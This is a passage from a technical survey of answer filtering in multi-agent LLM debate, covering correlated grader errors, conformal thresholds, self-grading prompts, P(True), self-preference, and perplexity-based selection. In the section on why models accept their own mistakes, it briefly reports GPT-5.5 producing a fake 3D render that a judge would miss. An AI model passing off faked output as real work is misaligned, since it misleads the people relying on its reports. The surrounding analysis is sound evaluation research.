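If half of the questions are easy, with each answer right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with each answer right 30% of the time, average accuracy is still 60%. But all three answers are wrong on 17% of questions, compared with 6% when every question is equally hard. A filter can separate right answers from wrong ones only on questions that have both, and the share of such questions falls from 72% to 45%. Iyengar gives a real example of wrong answers clustering on hard questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in a MATH sample 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for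 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

A misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer can also lead it to grade that answer as correct. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told the source of each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other errors, even after a statistical adjustment for lenient judges and for errors that are hard for any judge to spot. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors.

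At those ratios, if the grader in the earlier example accepts half of other models' wrong answers, it would accept 70% to 90% of its own. With 60% of answers right at the start, the share of right answers among those it accepts would fall from 73% to between 66% and 60%, and at 60% the filter achieves nothing. Medical images may be an unusually bad case, since Jin and colleagues found more false acceptances there than on general image questions.

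Hiding the answer from the grader doesn't remove the problem. When the models in that study answered the question again without seeing the wrong answer, they made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

Whether a model catches a wrong answer may depend less on who wrote it than on how plausible it is. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a model given wrong answers it had not written changed 75% of those chosen to be hard to reject and 99% of those unrelated to the question. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking advanced mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so the errors GPT-5 found hardest to catch were another model's. Whichever model wrote the answers, a filter most easily removes the wrong ones that were least likely to mislead anyone.

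Asking for more grades helps less when the graders' errors are correlated. If $N$ graders have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, a formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that they are equivalent to $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

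Grading each answer more times can make a filter worse. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of Iyengar's eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one call raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by only 2.6%, so a slightly larger share of the accepted answers was wrong. On GPQA, where fewer judges shared the same errors, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A grader from another developer should share fewer mistakes with the answerer, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more as models become more accurate.

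### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The cutoffs so far have been arbitrary. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to choose one that limits errors to a set rate, whatever the quality of the score. Their method filters the claims within one answer:

1. A model splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
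2. People check the claims in a calibration set of $n$ answers.
3. For each of these answers, the software finds the lowest safe threshold, at or above which every surviving claim is true.
4. It sorts the $n$ thresholds and, for an allowed error rate $\varepsilon$, takes the one at position $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up.
5. It removes every claim in a new answer that scores below this threshold.

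With 99 calibration answers and an allowed error rate of 10%, the software uses the 90th-lowest threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its own safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold the software uses, in which case every claim left in the answer is true.

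The score affects only how much text the filter keeps. Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers from GPT-4. On short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to 80%, but removed about half the claims. On MATH problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

In a debate, each earlier answer could take the place of a claim. The threshold would then ensure that in 90% of debates no wrong answer passes the filter. This guarantee has the same weakness as the exponential formula, because a filter that removes every answer satisfies it.

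Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much this matters for systems that search Wikipedia before answering. On real search queries with a 95% target, the filter left at least part of GPT-6 Luna's answer on only 17% of questions. Of those answers, 89% were fully supported. Counting empty outputs as successes raises this to about 98%. Across two models and three sets of questions, at least part of the answer remained in 17% to 60% of cases. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a range of 10% to 51% in related experiments with a fixed search procedure.

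The guarantee also holds only on average, over questions and over possible calibration sets. It allows many errors on hard questions if there are few on easy ones. With calibration sets of 25 answers, Mohri and Hashimoto's results had a standard deviation of about 9 points across sets.

A change in the data can void the guarantee. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists new phrasings of the questions and a different answering model as possible causes. Debate may cause such a change by itself, because the agents write their second-round answers after reading the first-round answers that passed the filter. A threshold set on first-round answers may therefore not hold for the second round.

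Reasoning raises another difficulty because its steps depend on one another. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of the usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, in which the step "$p^2$ is even" has no support if a filter deletes "$p^2 = 2q^2$". In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) address this by having a model map which steps rely on which. Their filter keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step relies on, and they calibrate the threshold on whole chains. On MATH problems, 90% of the filter's outputs were error-free, and it kept close to 80% of the claims.

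An error-free output can still lack an answer. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer. The filter may have cut the last steps from the others.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tested reuse by giving the model its filtered solution and asking it to fill in the gaps. The model's first attempts had an error rate of 28%. With a 95% target, the rate fell to 10% when the model completed solutions filtered as connected chains, but only to 26% when it completed solutions filtered claim by claim. With a 90% target, the rates were 11% and 17%. Both filters gave the model a second attempt, so the extra attempt alone can't explain the difference between them.

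## Asking the model to grade its own answers

The wording of a grader's prompt affects how many right and wrong answers it accepts. Tian and colleagues give the model the original question, a solution and a short instruction. The model must end its response with YES if the solution is completely correct, NO if any part of it is wrong, or NOT SURE if it can't tell. It may discuss the solution first, but the software reads only the label and turns it into a 1 or a 0 in the mask. The prompt contains no graded examples, no advice on how to check a solution, and no mention that the model itself wrote the solution.

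The grader is more likely to reject long solutions because a single flaw is enough for a NO. Suppose it wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps and catches an invalid step 60% of the time. It then accepts 82% of sound ten-step solutions and 33% of those with one invalid step. With 40 steps, the rates fall to 45% and 18%. At both lengths, the grader accepts a sound solution 2.45 times as often as a flawed one, but at 40 steps it rejects more than half of the sound solutions.

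Reasoning models make this worse because they write so much. Tian and colleagues kept only the first 4,096 tokens of long solutions from one such model, QwQ-32B, so a grader may have to judge a derivation that stops partway.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, grading removed every wrong answer in 71% of cases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 40% on MATH. It did so in at most 7% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

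Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized for mathematics, solves about 95% of GSM8K problems, yet grading removed all of its wrong answers in only 23% of cases. In 96% of cases, the answers it kept included more right ones than wrong ones. Tian and colleagues don't say how they counted questions that had no wrong answers to remove, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

### What grading costs

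Grading uses extra tokens because the model has to read every answer again. If $N_a$ agents each grade all the answers, and answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, one filtering step adds

$$N_a \sum_{i=1}^{N_a} T_i$$

input tokens by Tian and colleagues' count. Take three agents, a question of 100 tokens and answers of 500 tokens each. Two rounds of ordinary debate use 8,100 tokens, made up of 600 for reading the question, 4,500 for reading earlier answers and 3,000 for writing new ones. Grading by each agent separately adds 4,500. A single shared mask adds only 1,500, and if it removes one of the three answers, the second-round prompts shrink by 1,500 in total, which cancels the cost.

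The formula leaves out the instructions and anything the grader writes. If the grader writes 300 tokens about each solution, grading three solutions adds another 900. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, debate with self-grading used between 13% and 66% more tokens than ordinary debate.

### Reading a probability instead of a label

A label alone doesn't show how close the model was to choosing a different one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) uses the model's probabilities instead. The prompt shows a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score, called P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "(A)" as its next token.

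A filter can apply any cutoff to P(True) and use it to rank two answers that would both get YES. This ranking is useful because, in Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, the probability behind a 0-or-1 self-rating separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the rating itself.

P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It also works best when the model grades an answer immediately, because if it first writes a paragraph concluding that a solution is wrong, the probability of the label mostly reflects that conclusion. Even with immediate grading, the probabilities can be too similar to rank answers. In an example from *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), GPT-4.1 answers that California produces the most peaches of any US state and then gives "Yes" a probability of 1.00. The answer is correct, but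 the score would not distinguish it from a wrong answer that also received 1.00.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) uses a coarse scale. A model grades partial solutions to the Game of 24 as sure, maybe or impossible, depending on whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. "Maybe" means that an unfinished attempt might or might not succeed, unlike NOT SURE, which expresses the grader's doubt about a finished answer.

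Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, GSM8K, writing short programs and predicting the last word of a passage. Most of the work used models without chat training. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and the difference generally grew with model size.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 graded examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of answers. Tian and colleagues' prompt has no examples either. If a model's scores with that prompt also cluster around 50%, small changes in wording could flip many of its labels.

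Kadavath and colleagues also improved the model's judgments by showing it five of its own sampled answers to a question before asking whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question asks for the third president of the United States, and the samples are James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson. The model has to judge "James Monroe", and Jefferson's second appearance is a hint that Monroe is wrong. The improvement was significant on tasks with short answers but smaller on GSM8K and programming, where each sample is a long text and agreement between samples is harder to see.

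A debate already produces several samples, so a grader could read them all together with little extra computation. But some of the improvement probably comes from finding the most common answer, which the majority vote already does. A mistake that two agents share would also look like evidence that their answer is correct.

Kadavath and colleagues expected a model to be worse at judging its own answers than answers from elsewhere, because it rates its own mistakes as plausible. As evidence, they report that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. This only partly supports their explanation. If the pattern holds for every size, the smallest model must be better at judging its own answers than the largest model's. The result therefore suggests that the quality of the wrong answers matters more than which model wrote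 them.

### Self-grading with newer models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families before and after chat training. Each model judged all four options of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The calibration error of P(True) was higher after chat training for every model, rising from 0.027 to 0.113 for the larger Llama and from 0.043 to 0.318 for the larger Gemma.

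The same option then appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher when the option appeared as the model's reply. When the models rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 26.8 points. The models had not chosen most of these options themselves, so the effect came from where the text appeared in the conversation rather than from any resemblance to their own writing.

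At a cutoff of 0.5, a rise of that size would turn an answer scoring 0.42 from a NO into a YES. If every answer's score rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but more wrong answers would pass the cutoff. Tian and colleagues' prompt should avoid most of this problem because it presents the solution as material to evaluate. An agent that grades its previous reply within the same conversation would be more prone to it.

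The strongest recent models are also often confident when they are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an audit of models from six labs, in which each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Among 167 wrong answers to questions with buried evidence, 120 had a confidence of about 80 or more, and 15 were below 50. A filter that dropped every answer below 50 would have removed 9% of the wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with an average of about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more and matched its accuracy better.

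An overconfident model can still rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine conjectures, or 10%. It still solved a larger share of the problems it was most confident about, which gave its estimates an AUROC of 0.714. The model made these estimates before attempting the problems, and they compared different problems, so they are weaker evidence about its ability to choose among finished answers to one question.

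*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that as models became larger, more extensively trained or more accurate, they became less effective at checking their own solutions and more effective at checking solutions from other model families. Checking by a model from another family was often more useful than self-checking.

This finding is compatible with *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which reports that models that solve a task well also judge it well. If a model is right 95% of the time, a grader that marks all its answers YES is also right 95% of the time, but it removes nothing. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors for a filter to catch, and those errors tend to be ones the model would also grade as correct.

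### Why models accept their own mistakes

A model that lacks a fact or skill when it answers a question usually still lacks it when it grades the answer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D render that GPT-5.5 produced. A judge would have to open the project and inspect the geometry to catch it, and a model that can't operate the software reliably won't do that. An automated grader isn't always much worse than a human one, though. The same article cites a grader that OpenAI built for GDPval, a test based on professional work, which agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

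Some mistakes have causes other than missing knowledge. For *Beyond Calibration*, two annotators sorted 200 wrong responses into knowledge gaps, invented facts or theorems, and faulty reasoning without invented facts. Self-grading is more likely to catch some kinds of mistake than others, so the kind of mistake affects whether a wrong answer passes the filter.

Suppose that half of a model's wrong answers are careless slips and half come from a misconception, and that the grader rejects 80% of the slips but only 20% of the misconceptions. It then accepts half of the wrong answers, about the rate Iyengar measured for judges on competition mathematics. But 80% of the wrong answers it accepts come from the misconception, up from 50% before filtering. Slips tend to give scattered results, while agents with the same misconception often reach the same wrong answer. The filter therefore leaves fewer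 wrong answers, but those left are more likely to agree with one another, which makes them more persuasive in a debate.

Models also tend to favor their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference (favoring one's own output over text by people or other models) from self-recognition (being able to tell one's own output from other text). A model can show self-preference without self-recognition, for instance because it gives high ratings to text that resembles what it would write.

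Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model's answer may be the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* separates these cases from harmful ones, in which a model favors its own answer over an objectively better one. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. Harmful self-preference persisted on questions the model itself got wrong, and it was more pronounced in strong models when they erred. Writing a long chain of reasoning before judging reduced harmful self-preference.

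When every agent in a debate is a copy of one model, a general preference for that model's writing raises all the scores without favoring any one answer. A preference for familiar reasoning can still favor some answers over others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that models often favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that training for reasoning can strengthen this bias. In a debate, this bias would favor the model's most typical answer. That helps when the typical answer is right but hurts when it is wrong, which is when a filter is most needed.

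A solution's reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested models that judged answers with and without the reasoning behind them, and found that seeing the reasoning misled them. A model passed a similar share of answers whether it judged its own answer immediately after writing it or acted as a separate judge that could see the reasoning, so the reasoning alone was enough to mislead it in both roles.

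Removing the reasoning would protect the grader from this influence but leave it nothing to inspect. Tian and colleagues tell the grader to answer NO if any part is wrong, which only makes sense if the grader is given every part.

Models catch some kinds of errors better than others when they inspect an answer. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether models could recognize fallacious reasoning steps, using nine types of fallacy grouped into errors in content and errors in logical structure. Most of the models were less than 80% accurate overall, and most did much worse on the structural errors. "Half of 48 is 26" is an error in content. Arguing that a shape must be a square because it is a rectangle and all squares are rectangles is an error in structure. Both premises are true, so checking each one separately would not reveal the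 mistake.

Those models are now several generations old, and current ones do far better on simple logic. They still miss errors in harder material, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the advanced mathematics in *Hard2Verify*.

### Correcting and rechecking without outside help

Research on self-correction gives a related reason for doubt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to improve their first answers without outside feedback. The models struggled to do so on reasoning tasks, and sometimes their performance got worse. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position in its title.

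Self-correction can lower accuracy even when a model fixes a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. If the model spoils 5% of the right answers and fixes 15% of the wrong ones, it loses four right answers and gains three. A filter that rejects a right answer does less damage, because it doesn't replace that answer with a wrong one.

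Whether a model corrects an error depends partly on where the error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot", in which a model corrects an error it attributes to someone else but not the same error in its own output. The failure rate was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, according to a summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

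The models had some ability to find these errors. They used phrases that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "but", far more often after errors from outside than after their own, with 179.5% more on problems adapted from GSM8K. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's own text reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

This result favors grading in a separate prompt. A model in the middle of a solution has to interrupt its own text to fix a mistake. In Tian and colleagues' procedure, the model receives the same solution as input, with a request to evaluate it. This is close to the condition in which models did best. But a new prompt doesn't supply missing knowledge, so it should help more with slips than with misconceptions.

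Today's reasoning models check their work without being asked. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined solutions by four of them, including QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, to four sets of competition mathematics problems in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They had GPT-5 label every step in which a model reflected on its reasoning. These steps often made up about a third of a solution or more. GPT-5 then sorted them into "rethinks", in which the model tried a new strategy, and "rechecks", in which it verified an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks.

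About 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error and changed nothing. This rate alone doesn't show poor checking, because it depends on how many of the results were right to begin with. If 90% of the intermediate results were correct, a perfect checker would confirm 90% of them. The figure also combines correct results that pass with wrong results that the model misses.

Long and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence that many rechecks are unnecessary. They built a store of past rechecks, each marked as useful or not, and looked up similar ones whenever a model began a new recheck. If the earlier rechecks had rarely found anything, they inserted a short message telling the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% while accuracy stayed about the same.

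Rechecking was also poorly matched to problem difficulty. All four models had their highest proportion of reflective steps on MATH-500, although its problems are easier than those from the AIME. A filter that grades every answer is similarly inefficient, because it mostly confirms right answers on easy questions and applies the same effort to hard ones, where its grades are least reliable.

### When the grader should be unsure

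NOT SURE is useful only if the grader chooses it at the right times. Tian and colleagues don't report how often the models chose it, but their comparison of the lenient and strict rules gives indirect evidence. The two rules would produce the same mask if a model never used the label. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strict rule raised final accuracy on MATH from 71.2% to 81.4%. Variation between runs would not easily explain a gain that large, so the model probably used the label fairly often. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH changed by only two points, which is within normal variation. That model may have used the label less, or used it equally for right and wrong answers.

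Other evidence suggests that models avoid this kind of option. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last choice in MMLU questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. Giving it five examples did not fix the problem. Unlike NOT SURE, "none of the above" can be the correct answer, but to choose either one, the model has to decline the specific answers offered. In the audit of six labs' models, few wrong answers had a confidence below 50, which shows a similar reluctance to express doubt.

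Conversely, a model may answer NOT SURE only because that label is available. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) compares prompts for logic problems that allow only "true" or "false" with prompts that add "unknown" or "uncertain". As its title indicates, some of a model's abstentions come from the prompt rather than from real doubt.

The added label, NOT SURE, is also ambiguous. It is supposed to describe the grader's uncertainty, but "unknown" in a logic problem can mean that the given facts don't settle the matter. Suppose a solution claims without proof that a series converges, and the claim is true. One grader might answer YES because nothing is false, another NO because the argument is incomplete, and another NOT SURE because it can't supply the proof. Tian and colleagues' prompt doesn't specify which answer is correct.

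The prompt also doesn't specify how much doubt should lead the model to answer NOT SURE. In the counting model from the previous section, an earlier answer helps if it is more likely to be right than the agent that reads it. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would help an agent that is right 40% of the time and harm one that is right 80% of the time. The grader might mark the answer NOT SURE in both cases, and a fixed rule would then treat both the same way. With P(True), the designer can adjust the cutoff to the difficulty of the questions, if someone has checked what its values mean for that model.

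### How wording shifts the labels

The same solution can get a different label if the prompt sets a different standard. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* uses a prompt that asks whether an answer is factual, informative, unbiased and safe. A true but unhelpful answer could fail that test and pass Tian and colleagues'. A solution with the right result and one faulty step could pass that test and fail Tian and colleagues', because a grader that checks only whether the answer is factual might ignore the steps.

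A prompt can also push a model towards rejecting its answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that challenging models on their answers lowered their performance. Such a challenge implies that something is wrong, and a model may respond to that hint instead of checking the work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment shows the opposite effect, with an answer scoring higher when it was presented as the model's own reply. Both prompts change the context around the answer without giving the grader new evidence about whether it is right.

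Asking the model to reason before it gives a label reduced harmful self-preference in the tests described above, but the benefit varies by task. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence before and after solving each problem. Its confidence was much less well calibrated afterwards on logic problems, and slightly less well calibrated on trivia.

Anyone who uses self-grading therefore has to test the exact prompt on the same model and kind of question. A useful test includes solutions with known errors and reports the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, because overall agreement with the correct labels can look excellent when nearly all the solutions are right.

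### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

The main argument for self-grading is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Kadavath and colleagues saw some evidence of this. As their models grew, the gap widened between the accuracy of answers that passed P(True) and the models' overall accuracy. Their tasks included arithmetic, programming and trivia, where answers can be checked in very different ways.

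Checking an answer is easiest when there is a quick test that doesn't repeat the original reasoning. Substituting a solution back into an equation takes a line, even if solving it took a page. Checking a proposed solution to the Game of 24 requires only a little arithmetic and a look at which numbers it used, not the search needed to find one. A model can carry out such tests even when it could not have found the solution, and a mistake in the original derivation doesn't affect the test's result.

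The advantage sometimes applies to only one of the two labels. One multiplication is enough to reject GPT-4's claim in the snowballing experiment that 9,677 equals 13 times 745, but confirming by trial division that 9,677 is prime requires testing all 25 primes below 100. Similarly, a grader can refute a claim that an arrangement is the cheapest possible by finding a cheaper one, but to accept the claim it must rule out every alternative. On problems like these, a NO backed by a concrete counterexample deserves more trust than a YES.

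The advantage is much smaller for factual recall. If a model has wrongly learned that James Monroe was the third president, no calculation would expose the mistake. Other facts, such as the order of the presidents around Monroe, sometimes help, but only if the model has learned them. Checking answers to this kind of question requires an outside source.

Long word problems fall somewhere in between. The arithmetic is easy to verify, but checking it won't reveal that the question was misread. In the café example, a grader that checks only Agent 2's arithmetic will find no error. To reject the answer of $72, it has to go back to the question and account for the morning's sales.

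## Keeping the answer with the lowest perplexity

Lowest-perplexity selection doesn't ask the model for a verdict. It uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens while it was writing. For an answer of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the question and every token before it. Suppose a four-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. Their negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.223, 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.282, and the exponential of 0.282 is about 1.33. The one token with a probability of 0.5 contributes more than 60% of the total.

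The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means every token in the text had a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a coin toss.

### Why perplexity averages over length

Multiplying the token probabilities together would be simpler, but it would give long answers low scores even when the model gives every token a high probability, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. The product for the four-token answer is 0.324. If the answer continued with four more tokens of the same probabilities, the product would fall to 0.105, while the perplexity would stay at 1.33.

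Total probability and perplexity can rank answers in opposite orders. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.95 in a 100-token answer and 0.97 in a 200-token answer, the shorter answer has the higher total probability (0.0059 against 0.0023), but the longer one has the lower perplexity (1.03 against 1.05). Without perplexity's averaging over tokens, an agent that skipped steps would usually beat one that wrote them out.

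Averaging also hides isolated problems. Suppose a 500-token answer has one wrong number with a probability of 0.01, and every other token has a probability of 0.95. Its perplexity is 1.062. A second answer with a probability of 0.94 throughout has a perplexity of 1.064, so the filter keeps the answer with the wrong number.

### The selection rule and the reason for it

Tian and colleagues compute the perplexity of each answer from the last round and keep only the answer with the lowest. The rule needs no cutoff and compares only answers to the same question, so it still works when perplexity is high on all hard questions and low on all easy ones. A fixed threshold could then remove every answer to the hard questions and keep every answer to the easy ones.

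They argue that high perplexity usually means the model was not confident in what it wrote, so the answer is more likely to contain hallucinations or fallacious content. This is most plausible when the model is unsure of a fact or a number. For example, a model that is unsure whether half of 48 is 24 or 26 gives each number a lower probability than it would give 24 if it were sure.

However, perplexity can't separate uncertainty about the wording from uncertainty about the answer, because models also divide their probability between different ways of saying the same thing. If a model is equally likely to begin with "First" or "The café", that choice raises the perplexity as much as a choice between two equally likely numbers.

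The result also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Tian and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most models but 0.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, a temperature of 0.2 raises the 0.8 to 0.999. Perplexity can use the probabilities from before or after this adjustment, and the two versions may rank answers differently. Tian and colleagues don't specify which they used.

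In debates with more than two rounds, the filter may also favor repetition. From the second round on, each agent's prompt contains the answer the filter kept. If the software computes perplexity with the full prompt, a close copy of that answer tends to have low perplexity, so the next selection may keep the copy even if it is wrong.

The filter reduces the number of tokens a debate uses. In the earlier example of three agents with a 100-token question and 500-token answers, ordinary debate used 8,100 tokens. If each agent reads one answer instead of three, the total falls by 37% to 5,100. Tian and colleagues measured reductions of about 30% in almost all their tests.

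### Measuring how peaked the probabilities are

For the idea of filtering by perplexity, Tian and colleagues credit *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). But that paper filters with a different measure. At each position $i$, Fu and colleagues take the $k$ most likely candidates for the next token and compute

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j),$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th candidate. They call this "token confidence", and unlike perplexity, a high value is good. If the model strongly prefers one token, the other candidates have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, which push the score up. Token confidence therefore measures how peaked the distribution is.

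Perplexity depends on the token that the software actually picked. The table compares the two for invented probabilities, with $k=3$.

| Three most likely candidates | Token picked | Its negative log-probability | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.01 | First | 0.11 | 2.57 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.01 | Second | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | First | 0.92 | 1.24 |

In the second row, the model is fairly sure of one token but the software happens to pick another, so perplexity rises sharply while token confidence doesn't change. The code that Fu and colleagues published even drops the entry for the picked token and averages the other candidates. Evidence that their measure works is therefore only indirect evidence for perplexity.

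### Why a local dip may matter more than the average

Averaging token confidence over a whole reasoning trace gives a single global score. Fu and colleagues argue that this average can hide a breakdown at one step, so they also score parts of the trace:

- **Window confidence** is the average over a sliding window, for example of 2,048 tokens.
- **Lowest-window confidence** is the score of the worst window in the trace.
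- **Bottom-10% confidence** is the average over the worst tenth of the windows.
- **Tail confidence** is the average over the last 2,048 tokens, where the model draws its conclusion.

For example, one trace of 20,000 tokens might have a confidence of 12 except for a stretch of 2,000 tokens at 6, and another might have a confidence of 11 throughout. The global averages are 11.4 and 11, so the first trace looks better. With windows of 2,000 tokens, the lowest window averages are 6 and 11, so the second looks better. If a single bad step is enough to ruin a solution, the second ranking is more useful.

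Fu and colleagues observed that confidence drops sharply where a trace repeats words such as "wait", "however" and "think again", and they believe that these breaks in the reasoning lead to later errors. But the same words can mark the point where a model catches a mistake. In recovery experiments by Yang and colleagues, adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong reasoning raised accuracy. A filter that penalizes hesitation may therefore remove some traces in which the model corrected itself.

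### What filtering by confidence achieved

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces for each problem with five open reasoning models. In each of 64 runs, they drew 512 of these traces, kept either the top 10% or the top 90% by confidence, and took a majority vote weighted by confidence. They then averaged the results across runs. Four of the five problem sets came from mathematics competitions, including the AIME and HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament), and the fifth was GPQA.

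The table shows some of the largest gains and losses from keeping the top 10%, which left about 51 traces.

| Model and test | Plain vote | Tail | Lowest window | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

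Each of these tests has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to less than one problem, while DeepSeek-8B's gain on HMMT amounts to about four. Repeating the vote 64 times reduces the effect of chance in drawing the traces, but each result still depends on only 30 problems.

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to cases in which a model is confident in a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% of answers prevented most of the losses but also removed most of the gains. When answers were ranked by tail confidence, this left GPT-OSS-120B at 92.9% on HMMT and raised DeepSeek-8B only from 69.6% to 69.9%.

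Averages over 23 combinations of model and test give a better idea of the typical effect:

| Score used to keep the top 10% | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filter, plain vote | 83.0% |
| First 10% of the trace | 81.9% |
| Whole trace | 83.9% |
| Bottom 10% of windows | 84.0% |
| Lowest window | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

The local scores beat the whole-trace average by at most 0.6 points. Their clearer advantage is in limiting the worst losses. In the three cases where filtering by the whole-trace average did the most harm, it lost 12.6, 8.6 and 3.4 points, while filtering by the lowest window lost 0.9, 4.7 and 0.4. The beginning of a trace was useless as a guide, probably because it consists mostly of restating the problem and planning.

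Weighting the votes by whole-trace confidence without removing any traces left the average at 83.0%, so the improvement came from the filtering.

A lowest-window score can also stop a trace before it is finished. Fu and colleagues let 16 traces run to the end, set a threshold from their scores, and cut off later traces as soon as a window fell below it. Together with a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed, this cut the tokens GPT-OSS-120B generated on AIME 2025 by 84.7%, with an accuracy of 97.9%. Stopping traces this way would make little sense in a debate among three agents, because the 16 initial traces alone would use more tokens than the debate.

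### Hundreds of traces or three answers

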